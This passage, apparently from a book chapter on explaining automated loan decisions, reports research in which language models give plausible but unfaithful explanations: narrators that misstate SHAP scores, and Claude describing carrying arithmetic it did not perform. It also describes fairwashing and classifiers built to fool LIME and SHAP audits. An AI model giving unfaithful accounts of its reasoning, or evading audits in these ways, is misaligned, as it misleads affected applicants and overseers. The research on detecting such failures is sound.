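This average can be high even when the surrogate is useless. If the network approves 900 of 1,000 applications, a one-line list that approves everyone has a fidelity of 0.90 but explains none of the denials. Builders should therefore report fidelity on denials separately. *NN2Rules* (2022) also measures fidelity on cases the network gets wrong, since people often use explanations to understand errors. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) uses learning theory to estimate how much training data a surrogate tree needs, which is more principled than picking a round number.

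In *From MLPs to Logic*, Alsowail, Ho and Mackie (2026) extracted 14 rules from a network that classifies breast tumours. The network was 94 per cent accurate and the rules 89 per cent. Removing three "harmful" rules raised the accuracy of the rest to 92 per cent. Accuracy here means agreement with the true diagnosis, so a rule that lowers it may be either a poor imitation of the network or a correct record of the network's mistakes. Deleting a rule of the second kind makes the classifier better but the explanation worse. When a surrogate is meant to explain, fidelity to the network is therefore a better test of each deletion. Alsowail and colleagues warn that their rules are not an exact representation of the original network.

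### Reading rules from weights and activations

TREPAN and CORELS derive rules without using the network's weights or activations. Researchers call such methods "pedagogical", and call methods that do use them "decompositional". Suppose one unit in a loan network adds 3 for late payments, 2 for a high debt ratio and 2 for a short time in the job, and switches on if the total exceeds 4.5. Late payments plus either of the other problems gives 5, which switches the unit on, but a high debt ratio plus a short time in the job gives only 4. The unit's rule is therefore "late payments, and either a high debt ratio or a short time in the job". A decompositional method writes such a rule for each unit, then combines the rules layer by layer into rules from input to output.

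Alsowail and colleagues describe these methods as highly faithful but computationally demanding. Their faithfulness, however, depends on the simplifications they make. Craven and Shavlik noted that several of them treat every hidden unit as either on or off, although real units usually take intermediate values. They had also found in earlier work that such methods typically produced rule sets far too complex to understand. Surrogates have a milder form of this problem. Stan and colleagues report that compact rule sets miss unusual cases, large ones become unreadable, and extracted trees can change when the data changes slightly.

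### Proving which features fix the output

A formal explanation replaces sampling with proof. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the standard definition of an abductive explanation. Let v be the input to explain and S a set of its features. S explains the decision if

for every possible input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then b(x) = b(v),

and if no smaller set within S has this property. In other words, once the features in S have the applicant's values, nothing in the rest of the application can change the decision.

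To find such a set, a program starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time. After freeing each feature, it runs a solver, a program that either finds an application that would get a different decision or proves that none exists. With network B, the program first frees the district. The solver proves that nobody with three late payments and a debt ratio of 0.45 gets a loan, so the district stays free. The program then frees the late payments, and the solver finds an approved applicant with no late payments, so the program fixes that feature again. The same happens with the debt ratio, so the explanation is the late payments and the debt ratio together.

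This goes further than SHAP values, which were identical for networks B and C. In network C, either problem is enough for a denial, so the program can free the late payments and the debt ratio still guarantees the denial. If it frees the debt ratio first, the explanation is the late payments alone. The formal explanations thus distinguish C's "or" rule from B's "and" rule. For network A, the only explanation is the district.

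Paul and colleagues note that the problems underlying such proofs are typically NP-hard, so in practice solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem. A common compromise is to prove the property only for inputs within a set distance of the original, using tools that check whether small changes to the input can alter a network's output. The guarantee then covers only applications that resemble hers.

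Paul and colleagues also reduce the work by explaining the symbolic and neural parts separately. In one of their systems, a network reads six handwritten binary digits, and a symbolic rule decides whether the top three form a larger number than the bottom three. For 000 and 101, the answer is no. The program explains the rule's decision first and finds that the two leading digits are enough, because a three-digit binary number starting with 0 is at most 3 and one starting with 1 is at least 4. It then has to explain only how the network read those two digits. This works only if the symbolic part makes the decision and the network handles each digit independently.

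A complete proof shows only that the applicant's exact values, three late payments and a ratio of 0.45, guarantee a denial. It doesn't give thresholds or intermediate steps such as "the payment record is poor", so it isn't yet a rule chain. Two networks that give the same output for every input also have the same formal explanations, even if they compute that output differently. A proof can also be correct but selective. For example, a network might deny everyone in district D and also everyone with both late payments and high debts. Our applicant meets both conditions, so the district is one valid explanation, and the payments and debts are another. If the bank shows her only the payments and debts, it has proved everything it told her, but she could fix both problems and still be denied because of her district.

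### Fairwashing

A bank can make the same selection among surrogates, and high fidelity does not prevent it. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define the practice in their title as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They built a program called LaundryML to show how a company could do it. It adapts CORELS to minimise

(1 − β) · misclassification + β · unfairness + λK.

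Misclassification now means disagreement with the black box. Unfairness is the difference between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes, and β sets its weight in the objective. LaundryML produces many rule lists, and the company picks the one that suits it.

The main test used Adult Income, a dataset from the 1994 US census. The black box was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000. Its unfairness between men and women was 0.13 among the people the company would have to give explanations to. Aïvodji and colleagues looked for rule lists with at most half that unfairness and chose the one with the highest fidelity. It agreed with the forest on 90.8 per cent of cases and had an unfairness of 0.058. They then used an auditing tool to rank features by their influence on each model's predictions. Gender ranked second for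 the forest and last for the rule list. On records of criminal defendants from Florida, the corresponding list had a lower fidelity, 74.8 per cent, while unfairness fell from 0.17 to 0.080. In an appendix, they report that the method also worked on a neural network.

A surrogate can agree with a network on most decisions without reproducing its gap in approval rates between groups. Suppose a network approves 300 of 1,000 men and 170 of 1,000 women, a gap of 0.13. A surrogate could match it except for approving 65 of the women it denied and denying 65 of the men it approved. The surrogate would then approve 235 people in each group, leaving no gap, and still agree with the network on 1,870 of the 2,000 people, a fidelity of 93.5 per cent. A short rule list can't choose individuals so freely, which is presumably why the real one kept some unfairness.

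Explaining individual decisions is easier still. Aïvodji and colleagues took the 2,634 women whom the forest had rejected and whose neighbours, the most similar tenth of the group, were treated with an unfairness above 0.05. With β at 0.9, LaundryML found a rule list for each woman that gave her the same outcome and had zero unfairness among her neighbours. The result is of limited significance because a list that rejects everybody would also pass, but it shows how few requirements an explanation has to meet when it only needs to match one person's decision.

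### Detecting a fairwashed surrogate

In the 2019 experiments, fidelity tended to drop slightly on people LaundryML had not fitted the list to, which suggested that such a drop could reveal the manipulation. Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* on four datasets and four types of black box, including neural networks. For most manipulated surrogates, the drop was too small to serve as evidence.

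Surrogates also matched models they weren't fitted to. One fitted to a neural network on Adult Income agreed with that network on 95 per cent of cases and with three other types of model on 93 to 95 per cent. The company could replace its network and keep the same explanation. This is close to narration, since the same text would pass as an explanation of four different ways of reaching a decision. Aïvodji and colleagues propose replacing fidelity with the range of unfairness among all high-fidelity surrogates of a given type. A wide range means that a company could choose a surrogate that makes its model look fairer, though it doesn't show that the company did so.

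An unfair model can also look fairer without any dishonesty. Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues (2022), in *Washing The Unwashable*, prove a version of this. Let T be the share of people approved by the network whom the surrogate also approves, and F the share of people denied by the network whom the surrogate approves. If T and F are the same for men and women, then in a group where the network approves a share p, the surrogate approves

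Tp + F(1 − p) = F + (T − F)p.

The gap between the groups is therefore multiplied by T − F. With T = 0.90 and F = 0.05, a gap of 0.13 becomes 0.11. An auditor can't infer manipulation just because a surrogate looks fairer than the network.

However, deliberate manipulation usually makes T and F differ between groups. In the example with 2,000 people, the surrogate approves all the women the network approved and 7.8 per cent of those the network denied. It approves only 78 per cent of the men the network approved and none of those the network denied. Shamsabadi and colleagues' method, FRAUD-Detect, measures how far these patterns of agreement diverge. To use it, an auditor needs only the outputs of both models and each person's group. The divergence was much larger for manipulated surrogates than for honest ones. A simulated company that knew about the test and tried to evade it could not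 get its surrogate's gap below 10 percentage points. This is the most promising detection result, but honest surrogates also make uneven errors, so an auditor still has to decide how much divergence is suspicious.

If fairness is the only concern, an auditor can skip the surrogate and measure the gap in the network's own decisions, but companies can manipulate this measurement too. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how a company could pass an audit by adjusting the sample of data the auditor sees, and which statistical tests might reveal it. If the auditor chooses the questions instead, the company can alter its answers. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) argues that an auditor can detect the changes only with some prior idea of the likely answers.

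Cryptography allows a stricter check. In *FairProof* (2024), a company commits to a hidden network and then proves, without revealing the weights, that a fairness certificate was correctly computed from it. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) produced a proof of fairness for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Such proofs can support a claim about fairness, but they don't explain any particular decision.

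It is harder to police how someone chooses among explanations of a single decision. Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, study explanations that describe a change to the application which would have led to approval. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. It would have approved a man earning €28,000 who was otherwise identical, or a 31-year-old woman with a permanent job and an income of €26,000. If the bank prefers explanations that change the fewest features, it should give her the one that mentions gender. If it prefers the smallest total distance after rescaling the features, the one that mentions a permanent job is narrowly better. Both criteria are defensible, so a bank can look at the possible explanations first and then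 announce the criterion that selects the one it wants to give.

Hinns and colleagues found that even auditors with full access to the procedure often couldn't distinguish cherry-picked explanations from honest ones, because ordinary choices of method and settings caused more variation than cherry-picking. They therefore recommend constraining the procedure in advance rather than trying to detect abuse later. For a loan module, that would mean fixing the knowledge base, the search order, the penalty λ and the tie-breaking rule before the module explains any decision. An auditor could then rerun the module on the same application, but matching results on a few applications would not prove that the bank had followed the procedure for everyone else.

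## Prompting a language model to narrate another model's decision

Knowledge bases and surrogates take work to build, and they produce lists of rules that few refused applicants would want to read. Developers increasingly use a narrator instead, a language model that turns the decision and its feature scores into ordinary prose.

### From prediction to prose

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, describe the usual pipeline:

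1. The decision model produces a probability, such as a 70 per cent risk of default, and the lender refuses the loan if the probability reaches a threshold.
2. A program computes a SHAP value for each input feature.
3. The program ranks the features by the size of their SHAP values, ignoring the sign, and keeps the top few (three in this study).
4. The program fills in a prompt template.
5. The narrator writes the explanation.

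The prompt template first describes the data and what the decision model predicts. It explains that a larger SHAP value means a stronger influence and that a positive one pushes towards the unfavourable outcome. It then lists the applicant's feature values beside the averages for accepted applicants, followed by the probability and the threshold, and then the top three features with their scores. The narrator has 250 words to explain the probability and each top feature's contribution, and to advise the applicant on what to do next. It may not quote SHAP values, use bullet points or discuss algorithms.

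One applicant in a German dataset asked for a 48-month loan. The decision model estimated the risk at 70 per cent, above the threshold of 25 per cent. The narrator, Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote that the length of the loan counted most against the application, since approved applicants asked for about 18 months on average, followed by a low checking account balance. Claude also wrote that the applicant's "critical" credit history had actually helped, and that over 40 per cent of approved borrowers had the same label. It advised asking for a shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months.

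Van den Bulck and colleagues scored this narrative as fully faithful to the SHAP values, but some of its claims have no basis in them, such as the claim that longer loans increase the perceived risk of default. The SHAP value shows that the 48-month term raised this applicant's risk score, but not why, or whether the model would approve an 18-month loan. A developer can check the 18-month loan by running the amended application through the model before sending the letter.

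Like the loan module that could not tell network A from network B, a narrator receives the application and the decision, but it also receives the scores. If its text doesn't depend on the scores, it can't tell the networks apart either. Even if the text does depend on them, it is faithful to the decision model only if the scores are. Most studies test whether the narrative matches the scores and assume that the scores are faithful. *How good is my story?* (Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens, 2024) states this assumption explicitly.

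### How SHAP divides up a prediction

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payout among players who earned it together. The score of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out feature i, where n is the number of features and |S| is the number in S. v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others are unknown. The second bracket is therefore the change in that average when feature i also becomes known. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the score is the same average over orders that we worked out by hand for networks A and B.

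Scores can also be negative, and these cause narrators the most trouble. Suppose a network estimates the probability of default from the debt ratio and the time in the job, and the bank refuses anyone at 0.35 or above. The average output is 0.30. If the network knows only that our applicant's debt ratio is 0.45, the output rises to 0.60. If it knows only that she has been in her job for eight months, the output falls to 0.20, perhaps because the bank's records include many newly hired graduates who repaid their loans. With both facts the output is 0.40, and the bank refuses. For two features, both weights in the formula are ½:

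- Debt ratio: ½(0.60 − 0.30) + ½(0.40 − 0.20) = 0.25
- Time in the job: ½(0.20 − 0.30) + ½(0.40 − 0.60) = −0.15

Adding the two scores to the average gives the network's output: 0.30 + 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.40. SHAP values always add up in this way, a property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. If the narrative matches these scores, the applicant will read in her loan refusal letter that her short time in the job helped her.

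Lundberg and Lee prove that only this formula gives each feature a single additive score while satisfying local accuracy and two other properties. The first is that a missing feature must get a score of zero. The second is that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. The proof covers how to divide up the output once v(S) is known for every set of features. With 20 features there are over a million sets, so general-purpose tools estimate the scores from a sample.

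### Whether the scores describe the model

The scores depend on which values are used for the unknown features. In principle, v(S) is an average over people who share the applicant's known values, but tools often treat the features as independent and take the unknown values from a background dataset. This can combine our applicant's eight months in the job with the age and pension of someone about to retire. According to *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, a different background dataset changes the quantity the tool is estimating, which is one reason repeated runs can disagree.

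The way developers encode the data can also change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) cites experiments in which ordinary choices, such as grouping ages into bands, shifted SHAP values even though the trained classifier stayed the same. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) argue that fixing the mathematical problems with Shapley-based scores makes them more complex, for instance by requiring causal reasoning.

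Even exact scores can mislead. *Explainability is Not a Game* describes an imaginary college that predicts how many extracurricular activities each student will take up. For honours students, the prediction is always one. Among other students, it is seven for arts students from urban households, four for other arts students, and zero for those who don't study arts. For an honours student from an urban household who studies science, honours status alone guarantees the prediction of one, yet its SHAP value is exactly 0.

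If all combinations of features are equally common, the formula starts from an average prediction of 1.42. Restoring her honours status first lowers the prediction to 1, but restoring it after her field of study raises the prediction from 0.5 to 1. Over all the orders, these rises and falls cancel, so her honours status gets a score of 0, while science gets −0.5 and the urban household gets 0.08. A narrator that followed these scores perfectly would tell her about her field of study and leave out her honours status, the one feature that settled the prediction.

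This is an extreme case. The article reports that, when the model is a yes-or-no function of four yes-or-no features, SHAP never gives zero to every feature that matters and a non-zero score to every feature that doesn't. SHAP is also correct by its own definition, since it explains why a prediction differs from the average, not what guarantees the prediction. But a reader told that a feature was "the most important factor" will probably assume that it settled the outcome.

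A dishonest developer can exploit the artificial inputs. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed this for SHAP and for LIME, a related method that fits a simple model to the decision model's behaviour around one input. Both methods query the model with altered records, which often look different from real ones. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that judged real people by race or sex alone but switched to a harmless feature when a record looked artificial. On data about criminal defendants in Florida, LIME ranked the harmless feature above race for every defendant in the test set. SHAP was harder to fool, but the attack still kept race out of first place for 84 per cent of them. The classifier that fooled SHAP agreed with the original race-only classifier on 91 per cent of defendants, so the attack slightly changed its decisions. A narrator could have reported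 these scores accurately and still credited a feature that had nothing to do with the decisions.

Builders can guard against unstable scores by running SHAP with several background samples and giving the language model only the features whose rank and sign stay the same. This would not expose a model designed to deceive SHAP.

### Comparing the narrative with the scores

It is easier to check whether a narrative matches its scores, because the table of scores contains the right answers. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues introduced an automatic check in December 2024. A second language model, the extractor, receives the narrative and a list of the features but not their SHAP values. For each feature in the narrative, it records three things:

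- the rank, meaning how important the narrative makes the feature
- the sign, meaning whether the feature pushed the prediction up or down
- the value, if the narrative gives a number

A program then compares these records with the table. Rank, sign and value accuracy are each calculated as

accuracy = correct items / items found in the narrative

Suppose the table ranks debts first, time in the job second and savings third. A narrative that swaps the last two has a rank accuracy of one in three, because the swap puts two features in the wrong place. If it also gets the direction of one feature wrong, its sign accuracy is two in three. If it gives figures for only two features and both are right, its value accuracy is 100 per cent.

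To test the extractor, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues had a narrator write 60 narratives from tables with scrambled scores. The check flagged all 60. It also flagged eight of 60 narratives that the researchers had written themselves. Seven of those contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording, and one was a false alarm.

They then tested four language models on 60 predictions about football awards, credit risk and school results. The narrators' sign accuracy was between 96 and almost 100 per cent, about the same as the human writers' 97 per cent. Rank accuracy varied more over repeated runs, from 90 to 98 per cent for GPT-4o and from 82 to 91 per cent for the other three, compared with 94 to 97 per cent for the humans.

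### Reversing the signs

A narrator could achieve high sign accuracy without using the scores, because most scores agree with common sense. It could often guess that debts count against an applicant and savings count in her favour. To test whether narrators used the scores or guessed, Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the order of the top features in the tables and flipped every sign. They gave the altered tables to the narrators and compared the narratives with the original tables.

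With the altered tables, 15 to 31 per cent of the signs still matched the originals, depending on the language model. About 4 per cent would have matched if the narrators had followed the altered tables as closely as the real ones. In the school data, the narrators most often restored the sign for past class failures, apparently because the altered sign implied that failing classes had improved a student's chances of passing.

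Those restored signs are narration in the strict sense, because the text reads the same whether the score is positive or negative. But the narrators followed most of the altered signs, even when the result was absurd, such as goals reducing a team's chance of winning an award. Real tables rarely contain so many strange entries at once, so the experiment is better evidence that narrators tend to restore signs than of how often they would do so in practice.

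The researchers had also hoped to detect bad explanations by their implausible justifications. They prompted the narrators to suggest why each feature might have had its effect, and used the extractor to collect these suggestions. They then measured each suggestion's perplexity, which is higher when a language model assigns the text a lower probability. When they edited 47 suggestions by hand to make them unreasonable, perplexity rose for all but five. But when narrators wrote justifications for the reversed tables, perplexity did not rise consistently, and for two of the four language models it fell. Presumably, the narrators had produced plausible arguments for false claims. Fluent, plausible prose therefore doesn't show that the underlying table is right.

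### Plausible falsehoods

Van den Bulck and colleagues looked for the same behaviour with unaltered tables. Their decision models were random forests trained on German loan applications, a survey of Saudi employees, Portuguese school records and US law school data. They attached an unfavourable decision to each type of prediction, so that an employee predicted to resign would be refused a promotion. They took 100 people with unfavourable decisions from each dataset and had five language models explain every case. An extractor from a different company checked the narratives and was fully correct on 94 of the 100 that the researchers inspected by hand.

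The table shows average accuracy across the four datasets, in per cent, when the prompt included protected attributes such as sex and age.

| Narrator | Sign | Rank | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6 | 92.4 | 98.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4 | 90.6 | 99.8 |
| Mistral Large | 89.7 | 80.5 | 95.0 |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2 | 72.8 | 92.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2 | 72.5 | 95.5 |

GPT-4o mini dates from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about the best current models. Lenders may still choose small models because they are cheap. Some, like Ministral 14B, can also run on the lender's own computers, so personal data never leaves the company.

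In 86 per cent of sign errors, the narrator presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the scores a "plausible falsehood". The two small models misdescribed more than half of all favourable features in this way, compared with 3 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In the German data, 43 per cent of sign errors involved three entries that sound bad but had counted in the applicant's favour: no checking account, no known savings and a "critical" credit history. GPT-4o mini never described these correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 did so 80 to 94 per cent of the time.

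Average sign accuracy therefore understates the problem. An applicant can guess that heavy debts counted against her, so she most needs an explanation when the model has treated a feature unexpectedly. The weaker narrators tended to fail in those cases.

### Why some groups received more errors

Some narratives followed the narrator's prior associations instead of the scores. The model of Saudi employees always treated one to five years of work experience as favourable. GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 cases, writing that greater experience "correlates with stability and commitment".

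This error depended on a person's experience, not on their sex or age, but it affected women and younger employees more often. In the sample, 53 per cent of women had one to five years of experience, compared with 26 per cent of men. GPT-4o mini gave the right sign for the most important feature for only 37 per cent of women, against 70 per cent of men. It did so for 34 per cent of employees aged 21 to 30, against 67 per cent of older ones. When the researchers changed only the age in the prompt, so that young employees appeared to be older, accuracy hardly moved (from 34 to 32 per cent), so the cause was the rest of their profile.

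In other cases, none of the top features supported the decision, so the narrator made up a reason. The top three features can all count against a decision because their scores are only part of the sum. Suppose the school assigns remedial classes at a 10 per cent risk of failure and the average risk is 15 per cent. A student's top three features lower the risk by 6 points, but many small ones add 3, leaving it at 12 per cent. The student has to take the classes even though all three top features lowered the risk.

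For a third of the Portuguese students, all three top features pushed towards a pass. The two Mistral models often described these features as risks. They told students who had never failed a class that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". All three top features pushed towards a pass for 44 per cent of students in poor health and 25 per cent of the others, so students in poor health received more of these errors, even when the prompt did not mention their health. Ministral's sign accuracy was 56 per cent for students in poor health and 75 per cent for those in good health.

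GPT-4o mini sometimes changed the facts instead. It told employees who had received outside job offers that they had received few, and then explained why having few offers counted against them.

The prompt contributed to these errors because it required reasons for the decision but supplied only three scores. A builder could add the average output and the combined effect of the remaining features to the prompt, and allow the narrator to write that the main features were all favourable. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test this, but they recommend including such cases in any evaluation.

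Removing protected attributes from the prompt doesn't prevent these errors, since other features trigger them. With the attributes removed, GPT-4o mini misstated the job offers in 20 of 38 cases, up from 6.

Removing them does help with what narrators mention. When the prompt gave a student's health as poor, GPT-4o mini mentioned it in 28 per cent of narratives, compared with 2 per cent for students in good health. In nearly half of its mentions of health, the model claimed that health affected the outcome, although the prompt stated that the decision model had not used it.

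Claude Sonnet 4.6 told 38 per cent of non-white law applicants, but only 12 per cent of white ones, that race and gender had played no part in the decision. This statement was true, but it used up part of the 250 words. Narratives for non-white applicants mentioned 15 per cent of the features outside the top three when the prompt included race, compared with 28 per cent when it didn't.

GPT-4.1 also wrote less positively about boys than about girls. When the researchers relabelled girls as boys, its tone became less positive, matching the tone it used for boys.

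Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant differences between groups, and only when the protected attributes were removed. With 100 people per dataset, the study could have missed small differences. It also used one English prompt template and one narrative per case and condition.

### Sending errors back for correction

Because the check is automatic, a program can return its findings to the narrator. He and Martens (2026) built a system that does this in *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives*. An evaluator extracts the ranks, signs and values from the narrative, compares them with the table and reports any errors, for example that the value for the feature "savings" is wrong. In some versions, a critic then looks up the right answer and gives the narrator corrections. The narrator revises the text, and the evaluator checks it again.

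The experiment started with 100 narratives from five datasets, about 30 of which contained errors. This batch was deliberately chosen as the worst of four, which left more room for improvement. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as both narrator and evaluator, and no critic, the number of faulty narratives fell from 30 to 6 after one revision and to 3 after two. Rank accuracy rose from 90.5 to 99.0 per cent, and sign accuracy from 95.8 to 100 per cent.

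Whether a critic helped depended on the language model. Claude could correct an error after being told only where it was, presumably because the prompt still contained the table, but DeepSeek-V3.2 often could not. DeepSeek-V3.2 left 14 faulty narratives without a critic, 10 of them because the evaluator's report did not give the right answer, and five with one. Across the five models tested, a critic that followed fixed rules worked about as well as one that used a language model to summarise the corrections, so builders can start with the rule-based critic, which is cheaper.

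He and Martens also added an agent that suggested ways to make the text more coherent. With Claude, this left 28 faulty narratives after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell to 86 per cent. The agent recommended, for instance, grouping the favourable factors, which broke the order of importance. It sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. A builder who wants smoother prose should therefore run the faithfulness check after the last stylistic edit.

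The gains are probably real, but the evaluator that guided the revisions also measured the results. Some of the improvement came from wording that was easier to extract. For example, one narrative had called the effects of two features "slight" and "minor", which left their order unclear. The revision named the second and third most important factors, which also helps human readers. The evaluator also raised false alarms, which accounted for most of the errors that remained after nine revisions. A majority vote among five extractors reduced Claude's faulty narratives from three to one, but made DeepSeek's results worse in several versions, because DeepSeek was better at extraction than the models that could outvote it. He and Martens did not look for faulty narratives that the evaluator had passed, because the earlier validation had found none.

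The loop was also less reliable for longer narratives. After two revisions, GPT-5's rank accuracy was 97 per cent for narratives covering four features and 83 per cent for those covering eight.

The loop can only make a narrative match its table. If the table's signs were reversed and the narrator had corrected them, the loop would push the narrator to undo the corrections. If the scores came from one of the race-only classifiers that fooled SHAP, the loop could approve a letter that never mentions race.

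## Asking a language model to explain its own answer

A bank can also have a language model decide on the loan application and then ask it for its reasons. The same network is then both the decision model and the explanation module, so there is no table of feature scores between them to distort the information. While writing its reasons, the network can still draw on the activations that led to its answer, which the narrators in the previous section never received. But it may make little use of them and instead write the reasons a sensible loan officer would have given.

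### Answer first or reasons first

Whether the written reasons can influence the decision depends on the order in which the prompt asks for them. An answer-first prompt might read:

> Read the loan application below. Write "approve" or "deny" on the first line. Then explain your decision in three sentences.

A reasons-first prompt reverses the order:

> Read the loan application below. Assess it step by step in three sentences. Then write "approve" or "deny" on the last line.

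A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given all the text so far. It picks one, which becomes part of the text for the next step. Let x be the prompt and application, a the answer and r the reasons, and let the vertical bar stand for "given". The probability of a complete reply is then

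answer first: P(a | x) × P(r | x, a)

reasons first: P(r | x) × P(a | x, r)

With the answer-first prompt, the probability of "deny" depends only on x. The model writes its reasons after "deny", so they cannot have caused the decision, and rewriting them would not change it. The reasons can still be accurate. For example, the size of the applicant's debts may have affected the network's internal activity in a way that led to both the denial and the sentence about debts.

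With the reasons-first prompt, the answer can depend on r but doesn't have to. Suppose the model denies this applicant with a probability of 0.95 whether its three sentences criticise her application or praise it. The sentences then have almost no effect on the decision. If the probability of denial is instead 0.95 after critical sentences and 0.10 after favourable ones, the sentences have a large effect.

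A model's stated reasons can affect its answer and still omit the main cause. Suppose the model writes critical sentences about this applicant's debts nine times in ten if she lives in district D, but once in ten if she lives elsewhere with the same debts. Her chance of a denial is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 87 per cent, in district D, and about 19 per cent elsewhere. The sentences about debts do produce the denial, and rewriting them would probably change the answer. But the district largely determines which sentences the model writes, and none of them mentions it.

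Many current models write a long chain of thought before they reply, even when the prompt asks for the answer first. Such a prompt only sets the order within the reply, so the reasons given after "deny" are a second text that may not match the chain of thought. If the provider makes the chain of thought available, builders should save it, because it is the only written reasoning that could have affected the decision.

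### Networks that contradicted themselves

Researchers were training networks to explain their own answers before prompting became common. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, Camburu (2020) started with SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. She collected about 570,000 explanations of these labels written by people and named the result e-SNLI. For example, "A woman is walking her dog in the park" implies "A person is in the park" because, according to the human explanation, a woman is a person and anyone walking in the park is in it. Camburu trained some networks on these explanations to predict before explaining and others to explain before predicting.

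A good explanation of one pair does not show that the network used it. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, therefore looked for explanations that contradicted one another. Their method takes one of the network's explanations, forms a statement that conflicts with it, and searches for another input that makes the network write exactly that statement. They could get a network to justify one answer by saying that there is a dog in the image, and another by saying that there is no dog in the same image. One of the best networks of the time produced a significant number of such contradictions.

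As Camburu points out, a contradiction means that either the explanations misdescribe how the network decides or the network has learned a flawed way of deciding. If the network really did treat the dog as present for one question and absent for the next, its contradictory explanations would be accurate. Consistency proves even less, because a loan module that always cites debts and late payments will never contradict itself, even if the network beneath it bases its decisions on district. Searching for contradictions doesn't require access to the network's internal activity, so it is a sensible early check, but a builder can only use it to find faults, not to rule them out.

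### Learning to explain is separate from learning to answer

The networks trained on e-SNLI learned to write what a person would write about each pair of sentences. Language models learn in much the same way from far more text, including many human explanations of how people do things. Developers then train the models further on ratings of their replies. Someone who rates the loan explanation can judge whether it is clear and fits normal credit policy, but cannot see whether the district affected the answer. Both stages reward explanations that readers find convincing, without directly rewarding faithful ones.

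Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its internal activity. They used attribution graphs, diagrams that show which internal features affected which others as the model produced an output. A feature is a pattern of activity that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59 and traced how it arrived at 95.

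The graph showed two parallel routes. An approximate route combined "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get around 92. An exact route used only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which gives a number ending in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9.

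Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer. The explanation is partly true, since the network did combine the 6 and the 9. But the graph contains no carrying and no separate addition of the tens, and the explanation leaves out the approximate route. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to develop its own methods for doing arithmetic without writing out the steps.

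The researchers also checked that the features in the graph had real effects. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in other contexts, such as a list of references where the model had to supply the year of a journal volume. When they replaced it there with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the feature determines the last digit. The evidence for the exact route is therefore good, but the evidence that no carrying took place is weaker because the method, as Anthropic acknowledges, captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

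### One line of text for many routes

The addition case also shows that an explanation can diverge from the computation for a reason unrelated to imitating people. A network computes many things at once, but prose presents them one at a time. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3. A chain of thought may begin by working out how many times 3 goes into 24, while different components of the network may be recalling the answer as a fact, recognising 24 from the eight times table and doing the division. A single sequence of sentences can follow at most one of these processes.

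A faithful explanation could describe several routes in turn, as the account of 36 + 59 above did. Barez and colleagues argue that models rarely do this because they are geared toward concise and plausible text. If so, the problem comes partly from what developers train models to write, not only from how networks compute. A longer answer format might help a little, but not with routes that have no ordinary description, and many of a network's features probably have none.

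When a model reaches the same answer by several routes, it can lose any one of them and still give that answer. To find the square root of 144, it might recall that 12 × 12 is 144, run a procedure for finding square roots, and match the question to similar ones from its training. If the chain of thought mentions 12 × 12 and that line is deleted, the other routes still produce 12. Barez and colleagues relate this to the "Hydra effect", in which researchers block one part of a network and another part takes over.

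Their condition of causal relevance excludes from the explanation any step that can be removed without changing the answer. That seems too strict when the network has redundant routes to the answer. The network may have recalled 12 × 12 exactly as the text states, and the recall may have contributed to the answer, even though other routes would have been enough. Deleting a line can show that it was unnecessary for the answer, but not that the model made it up.

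Redundancy causes the same problem for the loan applicant as it did with formal proofs. A chain of thought that mentions only her debts may correctly describe something that counted against her. But if her district alone was enough for a refusal, that explanation may still be a poor guide to what she should do.

### Working backwards from an answer

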